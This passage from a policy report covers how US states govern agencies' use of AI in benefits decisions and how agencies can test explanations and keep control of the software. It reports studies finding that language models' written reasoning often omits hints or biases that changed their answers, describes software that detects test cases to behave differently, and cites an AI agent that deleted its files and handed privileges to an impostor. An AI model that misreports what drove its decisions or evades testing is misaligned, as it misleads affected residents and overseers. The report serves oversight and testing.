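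The rule keeps people in the process, but for the employees' benefit. An agency could argue that the nurse who signs every number the model produces still performs her duty, and her union might accept that if nobody loses pay. A resident who wanted closer review would have little say in the dispute. The protection for state employees also expires in July 2028.

Besides the statutes, New York agencies follow the state Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a policy that applies to third parties as well as employees. A policy can cover matters that the legislature has left out, but the office can rewrite it without a vote. In June 2026 the office removed a requirement that certain agencies, including the Labor Department, assess AI risks together with it. Agencies now do this largely on their own, according to Route Fifty.

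New York is meanwhile tightening its rules for AI companies. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a new unit that will work on chatbots, scams and harmful images, and will enforce a law requiring large developers of certain advanced models to publish their safety practices from January 1, 2027. But no New York statute requires a benefits agency to publish tests of the model it uses to set someone's care.

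### How other states differ

Connecticut, Maryland, Montana and Texas regulate their agencies' use of AI in different ways. The table covers their AI statutes but not the duties that agencies already have under due process and ordinary administrative law.

| State and law | Decisions covered | Duty to explain | Duty of human review | Power to stop | Proof demanded | Remedy for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
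| New York: LOADinG Act as amended | Employment decisions (lists); decisions that affect the public (inventory) | None | None, but agencies may not transfer existing staff duties to AI | None | None beyond the lists and inventory | None of its own |
| Connecticut: Public Act 23-16 (2023) | Any use of AI by a state agency | None | Left to state policy | An agency may not introduce a system that its head finds would discriminate unlawfully | Impact assessment before use; yearly inventory | None of its own |
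| Maryland: AI Governance Act (2024) | High-risk uses | Left to state policy | Left to state policy | Left to state policy | Yearly inventory; assessments as state policy directs | Left to state policy |
| Montana: House Bill 178 (2025) | AI decisions and recommendations that affect people's rights or duties | Disclosure of some AI use, but no reasons | Yes, by a person in a responsible position | Bans some uses outright | None | None of its own |
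| Texas: Senate Bill 1964 and the Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Mainly systems that make or control consequential decisions | General notice about the system | A state code of ethics must address human oversight | Bans some uses, such as social scoring | Agency's assessment of the system's risks and limitations | Complaint to the attorney general, but no private lawsuit |

Connecticut and Texas require agencies to produce some evidence about a system. Connecticut's assessment focuses on discrimination, so an agency could complete it without checking whether its letters give the true reason for a cut in benefits. The Texas assessment also covers the system's limitations. An honest assessment of this kind for the Arkansas software might have included a warning that nobody had tested how it treated people with diabetes. But a resident who didn't know about the assessment could not use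 it in her appeal.

Maryland relies mainly on an inventory and a policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, every executive agency had to appoint an AI lead, and the state's technology department then issued a Responsible AI Policy that forbids social scoring and emotion recognition. This approach lets the state adjust its rules quickly as the software changes, but it also makes the strength of the protection depend on the current policy, as in New York.

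Montana has the clearest duty of human review of the five, and its law also limits mass surveillance and bans AI that manipulates people's behavior. The law requires a person to make the final judgment but does not specify how an agency can prove that the reviewer did more than sign. New York's deleted assessments would complement the Montana rule by showing what the reviewer was judging.

None of the five statutes requires an agency to tell the home-care resident which answers lowered her hours. Kentucky's Senate Bill 4 (2025) comes a little closer by requiring agencies to disclose when they use generative or high-risk AI to make a decision about an individual, but disclosing that AI was used does not explain the decision. To get reasons, residents of all these states still depend mostly on the due process rulings and the benefit program's rules.

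Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, probably does not fill this gap. The state's 2024 AI act placed duties on developers and on "deployers", defined as persons doing business in the state, which describes an insurer or a landlord much better than a state benefits office. The 2024 act did cover decisions about essential government services, but it could apply to a contractor that decides who gets a service without binding the agency itself. The new act would bind an agency only if its definitions included public bodies, and it seems more likely to bind the agency's vendor.

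Carrying out AI statutes takes staff and money. Fox-Sowell cites a November 2026 report by the national association of state chief information officers, which found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI. But 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. A state with few staff and no AI budget can still compile an inventory by sending agencies a form. Testing a model takes specialists and time, which may be one reason legislatures have required inventories more readily than testing.

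### Can the federal government override these laws?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The ban did not clearly exempt rules for a state's own agencies. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but by November Republican lawmakers were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

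President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, although Fox-Sowell describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of certain federal broadband money. It also directed White House officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on a state government's own procurement and use of AI. The order did not expressly extend that exemption to the lawsuits.

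Two drafts have followed in Congress:

- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the targets as state laws related to AI development. Montana's duty of human review concerns how an agency uses AI, so it would seem to survive. A requirement that any model the state buys must be able to explain its outputs is less safe, because a vendor could argue that it regulates how companies develop models.

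- In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, and it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. For state agencies, the effect would depend on whether the final text treats a state's instructions to its own officials as AI regulation.

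Neither draft had become law by late 2026. In mid-November the House proposal, known as the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft, and a coalition of state lawmakers had urged Congress to reject it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard. For now the state laws on agencies' use of AI remain in force.

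### Does a state have a right to govern its own administration?

A state would have good constitutional arguments against a federal law controlling how it supervises its own officials. Under the Tenth Amendment, Congress cannot order a state to carry out a federal program. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court added that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law. Congress can override state law only by regulating private actors, for example by giving companies a right to sell a product free of state restrictions. A federal ban on state laws requiring human review of state benefit decisions would instruct the state without regulating any private actor.

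Courts also hesitate to read a vague federal law as interfering with a state's internal organization. Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League (2004) concerned a federal statute that barred states from prohibiting "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. Missouri had forbidden its own cities to offer them, and the cities argued that they were entities too. The Supreme Court sided with the state because Congress had not said clearly enough that it meant to interfere between a state and its own subdivisions. A federal law that overrode "any state law regulating AI" would face the same objection if someone used it against a state's rules for its own agencies.

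A third argument is that the state is acting as a buyer. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that federal labor law did not stop a Massachusetts agency from setting labor terms for a construction project it was paying for, since a private buyer could have done the same. By analogy, a state that refuses to buy a model it cannot inspect is choosing a product, as a hospital or bank might. The analogy fails if the state uses its purchases to punish a company for something unrelated to the contract.

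Congress still has ways around these arguments. In Reno v. Condon (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that limited how states could disclose and sell drivers' personal data, because the law regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to regulate their own citizens. A federal law that set the same rules for every user of AI, public or private, might be upheld for the same reason.

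Federal money is probably the more powerful tool. Medicaid pays for much of the home care that states provide, and Congress can attach conditions to that money as long as they are clear, related to the program and not coercive. It could set deadlines for processing cases, which might make close human review impractical. The constitutional argument is therefore strong against a general ban but much weaker against a condition written into a benefit program. Congress could not release a state from the Fourteenth Amendment in either case, so the resident would keep her right to adequate notice.

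### Do these laws slow down useful services?

In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use*, a commentary for the free-market Reason Foundation, Sill (2026) argues that AI can speed up routine, well-defined work and leave staff more time for complex cases. Every required assessment takes up some of that time. An agency with no AI budget may find it easier to keep the old paper process, and people waiting for care would then wait longer. This delay is easy to overlook because nobody sues an agency for not introducing a faster system.

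New York's repealed 2025 law could have delayed the correction of a faulty model. If the home-care agency had discovered that its model gave too little weight to diabetes, it would have needed a new assessment before correcting the weight, because the correction is a material change. The text leaves unclear whether the 30-day waiting period also applied to changes. If it did, the faulty model could have decided about 3,300 more cases during the wait. The agency could have set the hours by hand for that month, but only if it still had enough people who knew how.

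The main reply is that software can cause delays too. Sill, who supports testing and human oversight, gives the example of a screening tool that wrongly flags an application as suspicious, which makes the applicant wait while staff review it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a fraud detection system in California improperly flagged 600,000 people and delayed unemployment benefits. An agency that counts only its own processing time would record such a system as fast.

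Failures are also expensive. The same memo puts the cost of Michigan's abandoned fraud detection system at $47 million and of its replacement at $78 million, in addition to the $20 million settlement. An assessment before launch would have cost a small fraction of this, although it might not have found the fault, or the state might not have acted on it.

The reply is convincing for decisions such as benefit cuts and fraud findings, where a mistake can deprive someone of income or care, but much weaker for a tool that translates forms or sorts mail. New York's original law exempted spellcheckers, spreadsheets and other basic office software, and Maryland and Texas focus on higher-risk systems. A legislature could shorten the remaining delay by letting an agency correct a known error immediately and finish the assessment within a few weeks, as long as it records which cases the corrected version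 decided in the meantime.

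## How can an agency test whether an explanation is true?

An agency first has to decide which kind of explanation it is testing, because people use the word for three different things. The legal explanation is the statement of reasons, for example that the home-care resident can now bathe alone and the rules therefore allow her fewer hours. An account of the computation records what the software did, such as subtracting seven hours because of the answer about bathing. A justification written afterwards is an argument that 20 hours is right, regardless of what produced the number.

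The letter is truthful if it gives the reasons the software actually used. The agency has to check separately whether the law allows a decision on those grounds. If the software cut her hours because of her postcode, the letter could truthfully say so, but the law is unlikely to allow a cut on that ground.

### What a test has to cover

In a report for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what an explainable system should do:

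1. Explanation: the system supplies some evidence or reason for its output. A letter with a false reason would pass.

2. Meaningful: the intended reader understands the explanation. The resident and a hearing officer may need different versions.

3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. This is another name for explanation fidelity.

4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. If nobody in the training data had the resident's rare muscle disease, the software should pass her case to an official.

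An explanation can accurately describe how the system reached its decision even when that decision gives a resident the wrong number of hours. Explanation accuracy can also conflict with meaningfulness, since a complete account of the computation may be useless to the resident. The agency can keep the complete account on file, send her a short letter, and test whether the two agree.

The principles don't set a passing score, and Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing knowledge limits. An agency could start by submitting forms with rare diagnoses or contradictory answers and counting how many the software refers to an official. *Statement 5* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to explain the system, recommends that they explain its outputs, and advises against misleading explanations, but it also includes no method for checking whether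 an explanation is misleading.

### Readable scores

Testing is easiest when a person can read the model. Suppose the home-care model uses only three answers from the form:

hours = 12 + 7 × (needs help bathing) + 3 × (cannot climb stairs) + 4 × (daily meals she needs help with)

The first two answers count as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Version of the form | Needs help bathing | Cannot climb stairs | Meals with help | Hours |
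|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | Yes | Yes | 2 | 30 |
| This year | No | No | 2 | 20 |
| This year, with bathing changed | Yes | No | 2 | 27 |
| This year, with stairs changed | No | Yes | 2 | 23 |

The formula is itself the explanation for the decision. The resident's lawyer can work through it by hand and confirm that she lost seven hours because of the answer about bathing and three because of the answer about stairs.

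### Feature attribution

For a model too large to read, feature attribution gives each answer on the form a share of the result. A common tool called SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the answers as the players and the hours as the payoff. The share of answer i is:

φᵢ = Σ ( s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

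Here n is the number of answers on the form, S is a group of answers that leaves out i, and s is the size of S. The sum runs over every such group. The term v(S) is the model's output when the form contains the resident's real answers for S and baseline answers everywhere else. The formula amounts to starting from a baseline form, filling in her real answers one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much the hours change when answer i goes in.

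In a linear formula like the one above, the order makes no difference, so the share shrinks to:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

That is the answer's weight multiplied by the difference between her answer and the baseline answer.

The shares depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Measured against last year's form, they are −7 for bathing, −3 for stairs and 0 for meals. An agency could instead use the average resident as the baseline. If 60% of residents need help bathing, half cannot climb stairs, and the average resident needs help with 1.5 meals, the average award is 23.7 hours. The shares are then −4.2, −1.5 and +2. Both sets are correct, but she wants to know why she has ten hours fewer than last year, and only the first set explains that. A letter based on the second would attribute a loss of 4.2 hours to the bathing answer, although correcting that answer would give her back seven.

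Interactions between answers cause a further problem. A model might award 30 hours to anyone with one or both of two difficulties, and 20 to anyone with neither. If a resident is recorded as having neither, the Shapley calculation adds her two answers in each possible order and attributes the whole ten-hour loss to whichever is added last. The average is five hours per answer, yet correcting either answer alone would restore all ten. An exact Shapley value therefore does not measure what she would gain by successfully disputing an answer.

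LIME, another common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the form, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Because it picks the copies at random, running LIME again can produce a different explanation of the same case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found in experiments that LIME's explanations varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

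Different methods also disagree. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between their rankings of the factors was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The review also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties.

According to the review, many of these methods measure different quantities, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. The review recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, with the same factors and baseline, before drawing a conclusion. The agency therefore has a reason to commit to a method and baseline in writing before it sees any results. Otherwise it could run several methods on a contested case and report the result that looks best.

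A vendor could also cheat. Phillips and colleagues describe software that detects the artificial cases a tool like LIME generates and gives them harmless answers, while treating real people differently. An agency can make this harder by testing with real forms after changing one answer to another plausible one.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the result, such as the answer about bathing that would have given the resident 27 hours. Vendors with trade secrets find it attractive because it doesn't reveal the formula.

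A program can easily find counterfactuals for a form by trying each change alone and then every pair. With 30 yes-or-no questions, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, which a scoring model can process almost at once. The search may find several solutions. To get back to at least 30 hours under the three-answer formula, the resident needs two corrections, bathing and either stairs or a third meal. The agency should list both options because she knows which answers on the form are wrong, information the model lacks.

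The agency should not ask a language model to guess what change to the input would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by asking them to make a prediction, such as whether a person earned over $50,000, and then to change the input so that their prediction would flip. Without further instructions, the models nearly always flipped the prediction, but they changed far more than they needed to. Asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change, on average only 36% of their suggestions in the income task flipped the prediction.

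A true explanation can still mislead applicants about what they need to change if it leaves out another reason for the denial. Under federal public housing rules, a family is ineligible if its net assets exceed $100,000, and also if it owns a suitable home. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that was ineligible on both grounds, but the model's explanation mentioned only its assets. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would turn it down because of the home.

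To measure how often this happens, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs, including those for food aid, public housing and student aid, and had 20 language models explain denials. The programs could then establish whether any change to the facts in an explanation would reverse the decision. In the cases designed to have several grounds for denial, no such change existed for 37% of the explanations that stated a true reason completely. The strongest group, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, pointed to a workable change in 92% to 99% of these cases, but the group's average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. (These percentages don't describe real applicants, because the cases came from simplified rules and artificial combinations of facts.)

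The study also tested AI models as judges of the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, and these marks hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. The best judge told them apart almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An agency that reviews its letters should therefore ask both questions. Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the program that makes the decision, which seems right wherever such a program exists.

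### Four tests for the home-care letter

1. Recompute the decision from the record. Staff run the stored form through the stored version of the model. A frozen scoring model has to return exactly 20 hours. If it returns 22, the agency doesn't know what produced the original number and cannot truthfully explain it. Language models need repeated runs, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same input can produce different answers and different explanations. If a model awards 20 hours in 18 runs out of 30 and 24 hours in the rest, the resident lost four hours partly by chance, and no letter about bathing would be the whole truth.

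2. Change the factor that the explanation names. With the bathing answer changed, the hours should rise to 27. If they stay at 20, the explanation may be false, or a second factor may be enough to hold the hours down, as with the family that owned a home. Staff can find out which by changing the other answers too, alone and in combination.

3. Change the factors that the explanation leaves out. If the letter mentions only bathing and stairs, then a different name, postcode or style of writing should leave the hours where they are. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) contains a test of this kind for benefits, with 100 questions about eligibility and users whose writing suggested different identities. An agency can't try everything, so it should publish a list of factors in advance, including the ones the law forbids.

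4. Ask people to use the explanation. Claimants and hearing officers read the letter, see a slightly different form and predict the hours. A second group does the same without the letter. The agency can also give hearing officers files in which the assessor ticked a wrong answer and see whether the letter leads them to it.

For the prediction test, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide a useful measure:

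gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If hearing officers predict 60% of results correctly without the letter and 80% with it, the letter halves their errors, so the gain is 0.5. A gain of zero means the letter didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled them. Adding detail may not raise the gain. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues review, people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded them.

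The agency can test a random sample of its 40,000 letters a year instead of all of them. If it tests 300 and finds no false explanations, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the year's letters contain one. That could still mean up to 400 letters, so the agency might want a larger sample for cuts than for increases. Small effects of an omitted factor are harder to detect, and finding them may require testing thousands of pairs of cases.

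These tests are not conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures. Because these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, an agency that passes one test should say which one.

### Do language models report what drove their answers?

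Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An agency could file this text as its explanation if it reliably recorded what drove the answer. Researchers often test whether it does by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favors answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. Earlier researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

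The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers, according to a simple keyword count. This is the most worrying finding for a benefits agency, because a resident's letter would presumably come from the final answer. An agency that uses such a model should at least keep the reasoning text and compare it with the letter.

Hints in a quiz are an artificial setting, and a benefits system would get most of its information from case files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, either in the user's message or in a file that a tool had retrieved. All 15 were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when it came from a file. The gap ranged from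 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Preferences are not medical facts, but the result suggests that a model may be less likely to disclose how information influenced its decision when that information comes from a case file.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks closer to administrative decisions, involving loans, job interviews and university places. It compared pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. When changing the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Instead, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one case and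 acceptable in the other. Two Gemma models favored formally written applications by 3 to 4 percentage points without giving tone as a reason.

Nobody could have detected these biases by reading a single decision, because each explanation made sense by itself. The method can still miss biases. It finds only factors that somebody thinks of testing, and it found 85% of the secret biases that the researchers planted to check it.

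There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income and other subjects. Other AI models predicted a model's answer to the second case more accurately when they had its explanation of the first, and the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men and explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders. If 6% of the home-care agency's explanations were this misleading, it would send out 2,400 misleading letters a year.

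A model's written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested it by deleting one step of the reasoning at a time. On five of six tasks, a deletion changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time, while deletions rarely changed the answers of general-purpose models. A model that has to add up twelve months of irregular earnings probably uses the steps it writes down, but it may not when it decides from a case file that a resident "seems fairly independent".

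An agency can check a stated reason by experiment, without trusting the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error, the investigating AI replaced them with "a" and "b", and the error rate fell to 1 in 30. An investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs $1 to $2, so checking 300 sampled letters might cost $300 to $600, plus the time of the staff who read the results.

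The same researchers tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped an AI predict whether an edit would change the model's behavior, although such tools have helped find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. For now, an agency would do better to spend its money on rerunning cases than on these tools. It should leave a language model's stated reasons out of the letter until they have passed testing.

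### Should agencies use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would make most of these tests unnecessary by restricting the use of unreadable models. As Phillips and colleagues summarize her position, nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model is equally accurate. She argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model itself. The resident cannot know whether hers is one of the cases where the explanation is wrong.

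The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, though Rudin disputes that this is generally true. An agency can check for its own program by training a readable and an unreadable model on the same records and comparing them on cases that neither has seen. If the unreadable model set the right hours for 2% more residents, the home-care agency would make 800 fewer mistakes a year, and many people would accept a vaguer letter in exchange.

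The accuracy argument is weaker for home care than it looks. The model learned from past awards, so its measured accuracy is only how closely it matches the decisions officials made. If nurses used to underestimate the needs of people with diabetes, a model that scores as more accurate will reproduce that mistake more closely. Before replacing a readable model with a more accurate one, the agency should establish that the extra accuracy comes from better decisions, for instance by having independent assessors review the cases where the two models differ.

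Readable formulas also have limits. A formula with 200 terms can be read in theory, but it is too long for a person to follow in practice. A readable formula can also set the wrong amounts, as Idaho's did. And an agency can't use a short formula to interpret a doctor's letter.

Rudin's rule seems right for decisions that turn a form into a number, with the burden of proof on the agency. Those decisions use a limited set of inputs, each with a meaning that the resident can dispute. The rule is harder to apply when the evidence consists of letters, scans or recordings, though the part of the system that people can't interpret can still be kept small.

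### Letting AI find the facts and written rules decide

One way to do this is to have a language model read the doctor's letter and fill in the answers, then have an ordinary, non-AI program apply the legal rules to them. OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in France, already expresses tax and benefit law as code that anyone can run.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes such a design for benefits decisions. The language model passes what it extracts to a network of probabilities built around the conditions in the statute. The system then records which conditions it assessed, the evidence for each, and the probability that the person meets them. Officials can compare the conditions with current law and update them when the legislature amends the statute.

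The probabilities create a legal question, because a statute entitles people to care if they meet its conditions and has no category for people who are 70% likely to meet them. Somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough. Sending doubtful cases to an official would be safest, at least before the agency refuses or cuts anyone's care.

An agency can also check its letters against a formal version of the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* describes a system that translates the rules of CalFresh, California's food-aid program, into logic. A solver, which is a program that looks for contradictions, then checks whether an explanation complies with those rules. This could catch a letter that relies on an income limit the statute does not contain, but not one that cites a valid limit when something else caused the denial. To detect that error, the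 agency would still need to change the income and rerun the case.

If written rules make the decision, the first three tests become almost trivial for that part of the system. The program can list every rule that reduced the hours, which also solves the problem of the family that owned a home. Most of the remaining risk is that the language model misreads the documents. If the doctor wrote that the resident can bathe alone "with a grab rail and someone nearby", and the model recorded only that she can bathe alone, the rules would produce a faithful explanation based on a wrong fact. She could at least spot this error. The letter should quote the sentence that the model relied on, and staff should compare a sample of extracted answers with the original documents.

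A hidden bias in the model could still affect how it reads the file. If two people have identical doctor's letters, but the model is more likely to record that the 45-year-old can bathe alone than that the 85-year-old can, age has influenced the hours even though it appears in none of the rules. The agency can test for this by changing the age in the file and running the extraction again.

Writing law as code also requires choices that a programmer should not make alone. Colorado's benefits system had errors even though its code was readable. Officials would need to check each rule against the statute before approving it, and keep test cases with known answers to rerun after every change. Some provisions cannot be written as code. If the law grants "appropriate" help, a program can collect facts about how a person manages bathing, stairs and meals, but an official has to decide what is appropriate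 and give her own reasons in the letter.

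## How can an agency test whether officials can direct, correct and stop the software?

Even if the home-care letter gives the true reasons, disputing them does the resident little good if nobody at the agency can change the number. The vendor's manual may list an override field and an off switch, but the agency has to show that its own staff can use them on an ordinary working day without the vendor's help.

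The main international reference is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a voluntary specification from two standards bodies. It treats controllability as the property that lets a "controller" intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must show the controller its state, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. For the home-care model, an official would need to see which version is running and how many cases are waiting, and the software would have to pause when she tells it to.

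Three of the specification's terms are useful for designing tests. A control point is any part of the system where someone can apply control, such as a switch or the field for entering a different number of hours. A transfer of control, for example from the model to the staff, takes time and may have side effects. A safe state involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control and doesn't lead to any. Switching off the home-care model therefore doesn't put the system in a safe state if it leaves 160 residents a day without a decision.

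But ISO/IEC do not specify who the controller is, so it could be the vendor alone, and an agency needs stricter tests to prove state control. For the home-care model, state control consists of five powers. The pass marks below are illustrative, because none of the laws described so far sets any.

| Power | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Officials order a change, such as eight hours for help with bathing instead of seven, and rerun 200 stored forms | Hours rise by one on every form that records the need and stay the same on all the others |
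| Change one result | Officials correct 30 test cases and follow each correction through the agency's systems | All 30 reach the letter, the carer's schedule and the payment record within a working day |
| Stop the system | A timed drill without warning and without the vendor | No decision or letter goes out more than 15 minutes after the order |
| Return to manual work | Staff decide a full day's cases without the model | At the measured pace, nobody's care would lapse during a 20-day outage |
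| Approve every change | Staff rerun 1,000 past cases before each new version | An official has justified every changed result in writing, and no old error has come back |

### Changing a rule or a single result

Suppose the legislature decides that needing help with bathing should add eight hours instead of seven. Retraining the model to make this change can also shift other weights, so staff have to check the forms without a bathing need as closely as those with one. For example, retraining might also change the hours of residents who cannot climb stairs, which officials did not order. The agency could instead leave the model alone and add the extra hour afterwards in an ordinary program, as long as the letter and the records mention that step.

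A correction to one case can fail because several systems may hold the same number. Suppose an official changes a resident's hours of care from 20 to 27. The letter may show 27 while the carer's schedule still shows 20, or an overnight update may restore the model's figure. Testers therefore check each correction in every system that uses it, and check again the next morning.

A contract can require this power from the start. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a clause under which an official can override every recommendation and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. It also warns that a poor interface or time pressure can make an override unusable. The proposal is conceptual and untested, but the warning seems right. Ordinary officials, rather than the vendor's trainers, should therefore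 make the 30 corrections at their usual pace. Passing the test shows that officials can enter a different number, but not that they notice when the model's number is wrong.

### Timed stop drills

In a stop drill, a manager picks a busy morning and orders the model stopped without warning anyone. A colleague records when the last decision and the last letter go out. If a decision goes out every three minutes and the stop takes 15 minutes, five more go out. If staff have to file a request with the vendor and wait until the next morning, up to 160 more go out.

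A test of whether officials can stop the software should also cover letters waiting in the print queue. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about interrupting AI systems, points out that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Somebody has to find and cancel each of them.

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. A drill that only measures how quickly the switch works covers just the first. Perez studied how stops work in practice by having two language models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means in cases of physical harm, and mostly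 clear authority to act in cases of harms such as biased risk scoring.

Reported incidents are not a fair sample of all AI systems, but a faulty benefits model resembles the biased risk score more than the runaway vehicle. The home-care agency should therefore test how staff decide whether to stop the software, as well as whether the off switch works. The manager could give staff an invented complaint that residents with diabetes have each lost two hours of care, and time how long it takes for someone with authority to decide whether to stop the software.

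People may fail to use even a simple stop button. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when another rider was trapped in the same escalator in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents don't prove that the campaign worked, but they give an agency good reason to have officials rehearse stopping the software.

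The opposite failure is a system that anyone can stop. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to the owner's. The drill should include a stop order from someone without authority, which the system should refuse and report to an official.

The agency also has to decide in advance when it may switch the model back on. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. A sensible rule for the home-care agency would be to keep the stopped version and its records, find the fault, and restart only after a corrected version has passed the rerun of past cases.

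### Going back to manual work

Arkansas had no replacement for its home-care algorithm when Judge Griffen barred it in 2018. Four weeks later, the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 participants due for their annual assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. When Griffen lifted the ban that October, the paper reported almost 2,400 unprocessed applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments in a program that served 8,800 people.

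The state had nurses who had done this work before 2016. But a federal Medicaid official wrote that his agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve professional discretion. De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that the state had slanted its question. The state asked only after it had lost the use of the algorithm, and its officials didn't know whether they could keep serving people whose assessments were overdue. An agency's fallback therefore needs staff and advance legal approval.

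Griffen also ordered the state to publish how many people its nurses had assessed each month before the algorithm, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services explains on its website. This is the sort of figure an agency needs for planning a fallback, and a rehearsal can produce an up-to-date one. Suppose the home-care agency switches off the model for a day and finds that an official can decide seven cases by hand. It would need 23 officials to keep up with 160 cases a day. If it can spare only ten, the backlog grows like this:

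backlog = (160 − 70) × working days

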